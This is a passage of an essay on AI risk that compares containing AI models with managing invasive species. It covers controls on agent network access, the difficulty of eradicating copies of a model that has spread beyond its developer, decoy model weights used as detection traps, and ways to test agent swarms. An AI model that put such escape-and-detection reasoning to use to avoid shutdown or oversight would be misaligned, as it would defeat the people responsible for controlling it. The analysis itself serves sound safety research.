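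Repairs can also fall behind the discovery of flaws. If AI models found 100 serious flaws a week in widely used software and programmers could fix only 80, the backlog would exceed 1,000 within a year. AI can write fixes too, but owners still have to install them, which often takes weeks. Resilience is most convincing for harms that leave time to recover, and offers much less against a system that could disable the people and institutions responsible for recovery.

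### Lessons from managing invasive species

Governments have tried to stop invasive species at every stage of invasion, and have had more success when they acted early. In the 2000s, Canada and the United States made ocean-going ships flush their ballast tanks with seawater before entering the Great Lakes, which kills or removes many freshwater organisms. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem*, found that the rate of new invasions then fell by 85%.

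Rules on ships' ballast water work without anyone having to predict which species would be harmful. Limiting what AI agents can reach on the internet has the same advantage, since it restricts familiar and unexpected models alike. Controlling one route is less effective when there are many others. Network controls at one company do not stop anyone from downloading a model elsewhere, just as ballast rules do not stop people from emptying aquariums into a lake.

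A fast response matters a great deal when an invader gets through. In 2000, divers found the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* in a lagoon near San Diego. Crews covered the patches with tarpaulins and pumped chlorine underneath. The work cost about $7 million, and officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006. In 1984, the same seaweed had covered about one square metre off Monaco, but nobody removed it in time, and it spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean.

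In *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) found a similar pattern in California. Professional teams usually eradicated weed infestations smaller than one hectare. They succeeded with about a third of infestations between one and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000.

Eradication has worked best on islands, where the IPBES assessment puts the success rate at 88% over the past century. Eradication is probably less effective than that figure suggests, because people tend to attempt it where they expect it to work. On Guam, decades of trapping have not eliminated the brown tree snake, so inspectors use dogs to search cargo leaving the island. The snake has not established itself in Hawaii.

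If an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can shut down every copy. Once copies run on other people's computers, defenders have to find them all. If they had an independent 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, their chance of finding every one would be about one in 23,000. If the model is open-weight, even finding every copy might not be enough, since anyone could download it and start again. Small open models may therefore be harder to eradicate than the most capable closed ones, unless someone steals the closed ones.

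Early detection is more promising. Pest inspectors hang baited traps near ports, and in 2024 Anthropic described plans for a digital version that would use fake model parameters to reveal anyone who tried to take them. But a trap is useful only if someone responds when it catches something, and OpenAI's staff let their tests continue despite early warnings.

### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations for the next few years.

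| What to watch | If general intelligence matters most | If niche fit matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the worst incidents | Mostly the most capable ones available | Often cheaper or older ones that suit a common type of system |
| Pattern of incidents | One model succeeds in many unlike environments | Many models exploit the same few environments |
| After people close an opening | Capable systems soon find another | Harm falls and stays lower for some time |
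| If frontier progress slows | Growth in harm slows as well | Harm can keep rising as people deploy and adapt existing models |

If the number of running agents matters most, harm should rise with that number, and especially with the size of the groups that can communicate. If the causes interact, better models should increase harm most where openings already exist, at least until the models can create openings themselves.

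Ordinary incident counts will not distinguish well between these predictions. People use the most capable models heavily and give them wide access, so those models could cause the most incidents even if their greater ability did not make them more dangerous. Researchers would need the number of incidents per hour of use, broken down by the model's general score, its permissions and the state of the defences. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic makes a start by proposing to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Similar figures for open-weight models would be much harder to collect.

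A few years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence against the general-intelligence view if the danger begins only once a system far outthinks people. Amodei's forecast is more specific because its window of six to 12 months ends in September 2027. But he predicts what a swarm could do, and a swarm might have that ability without using it. The safest way to check would be to test progressively larger groups of agents on an isolated copy of a real network while defenders try to stop them.
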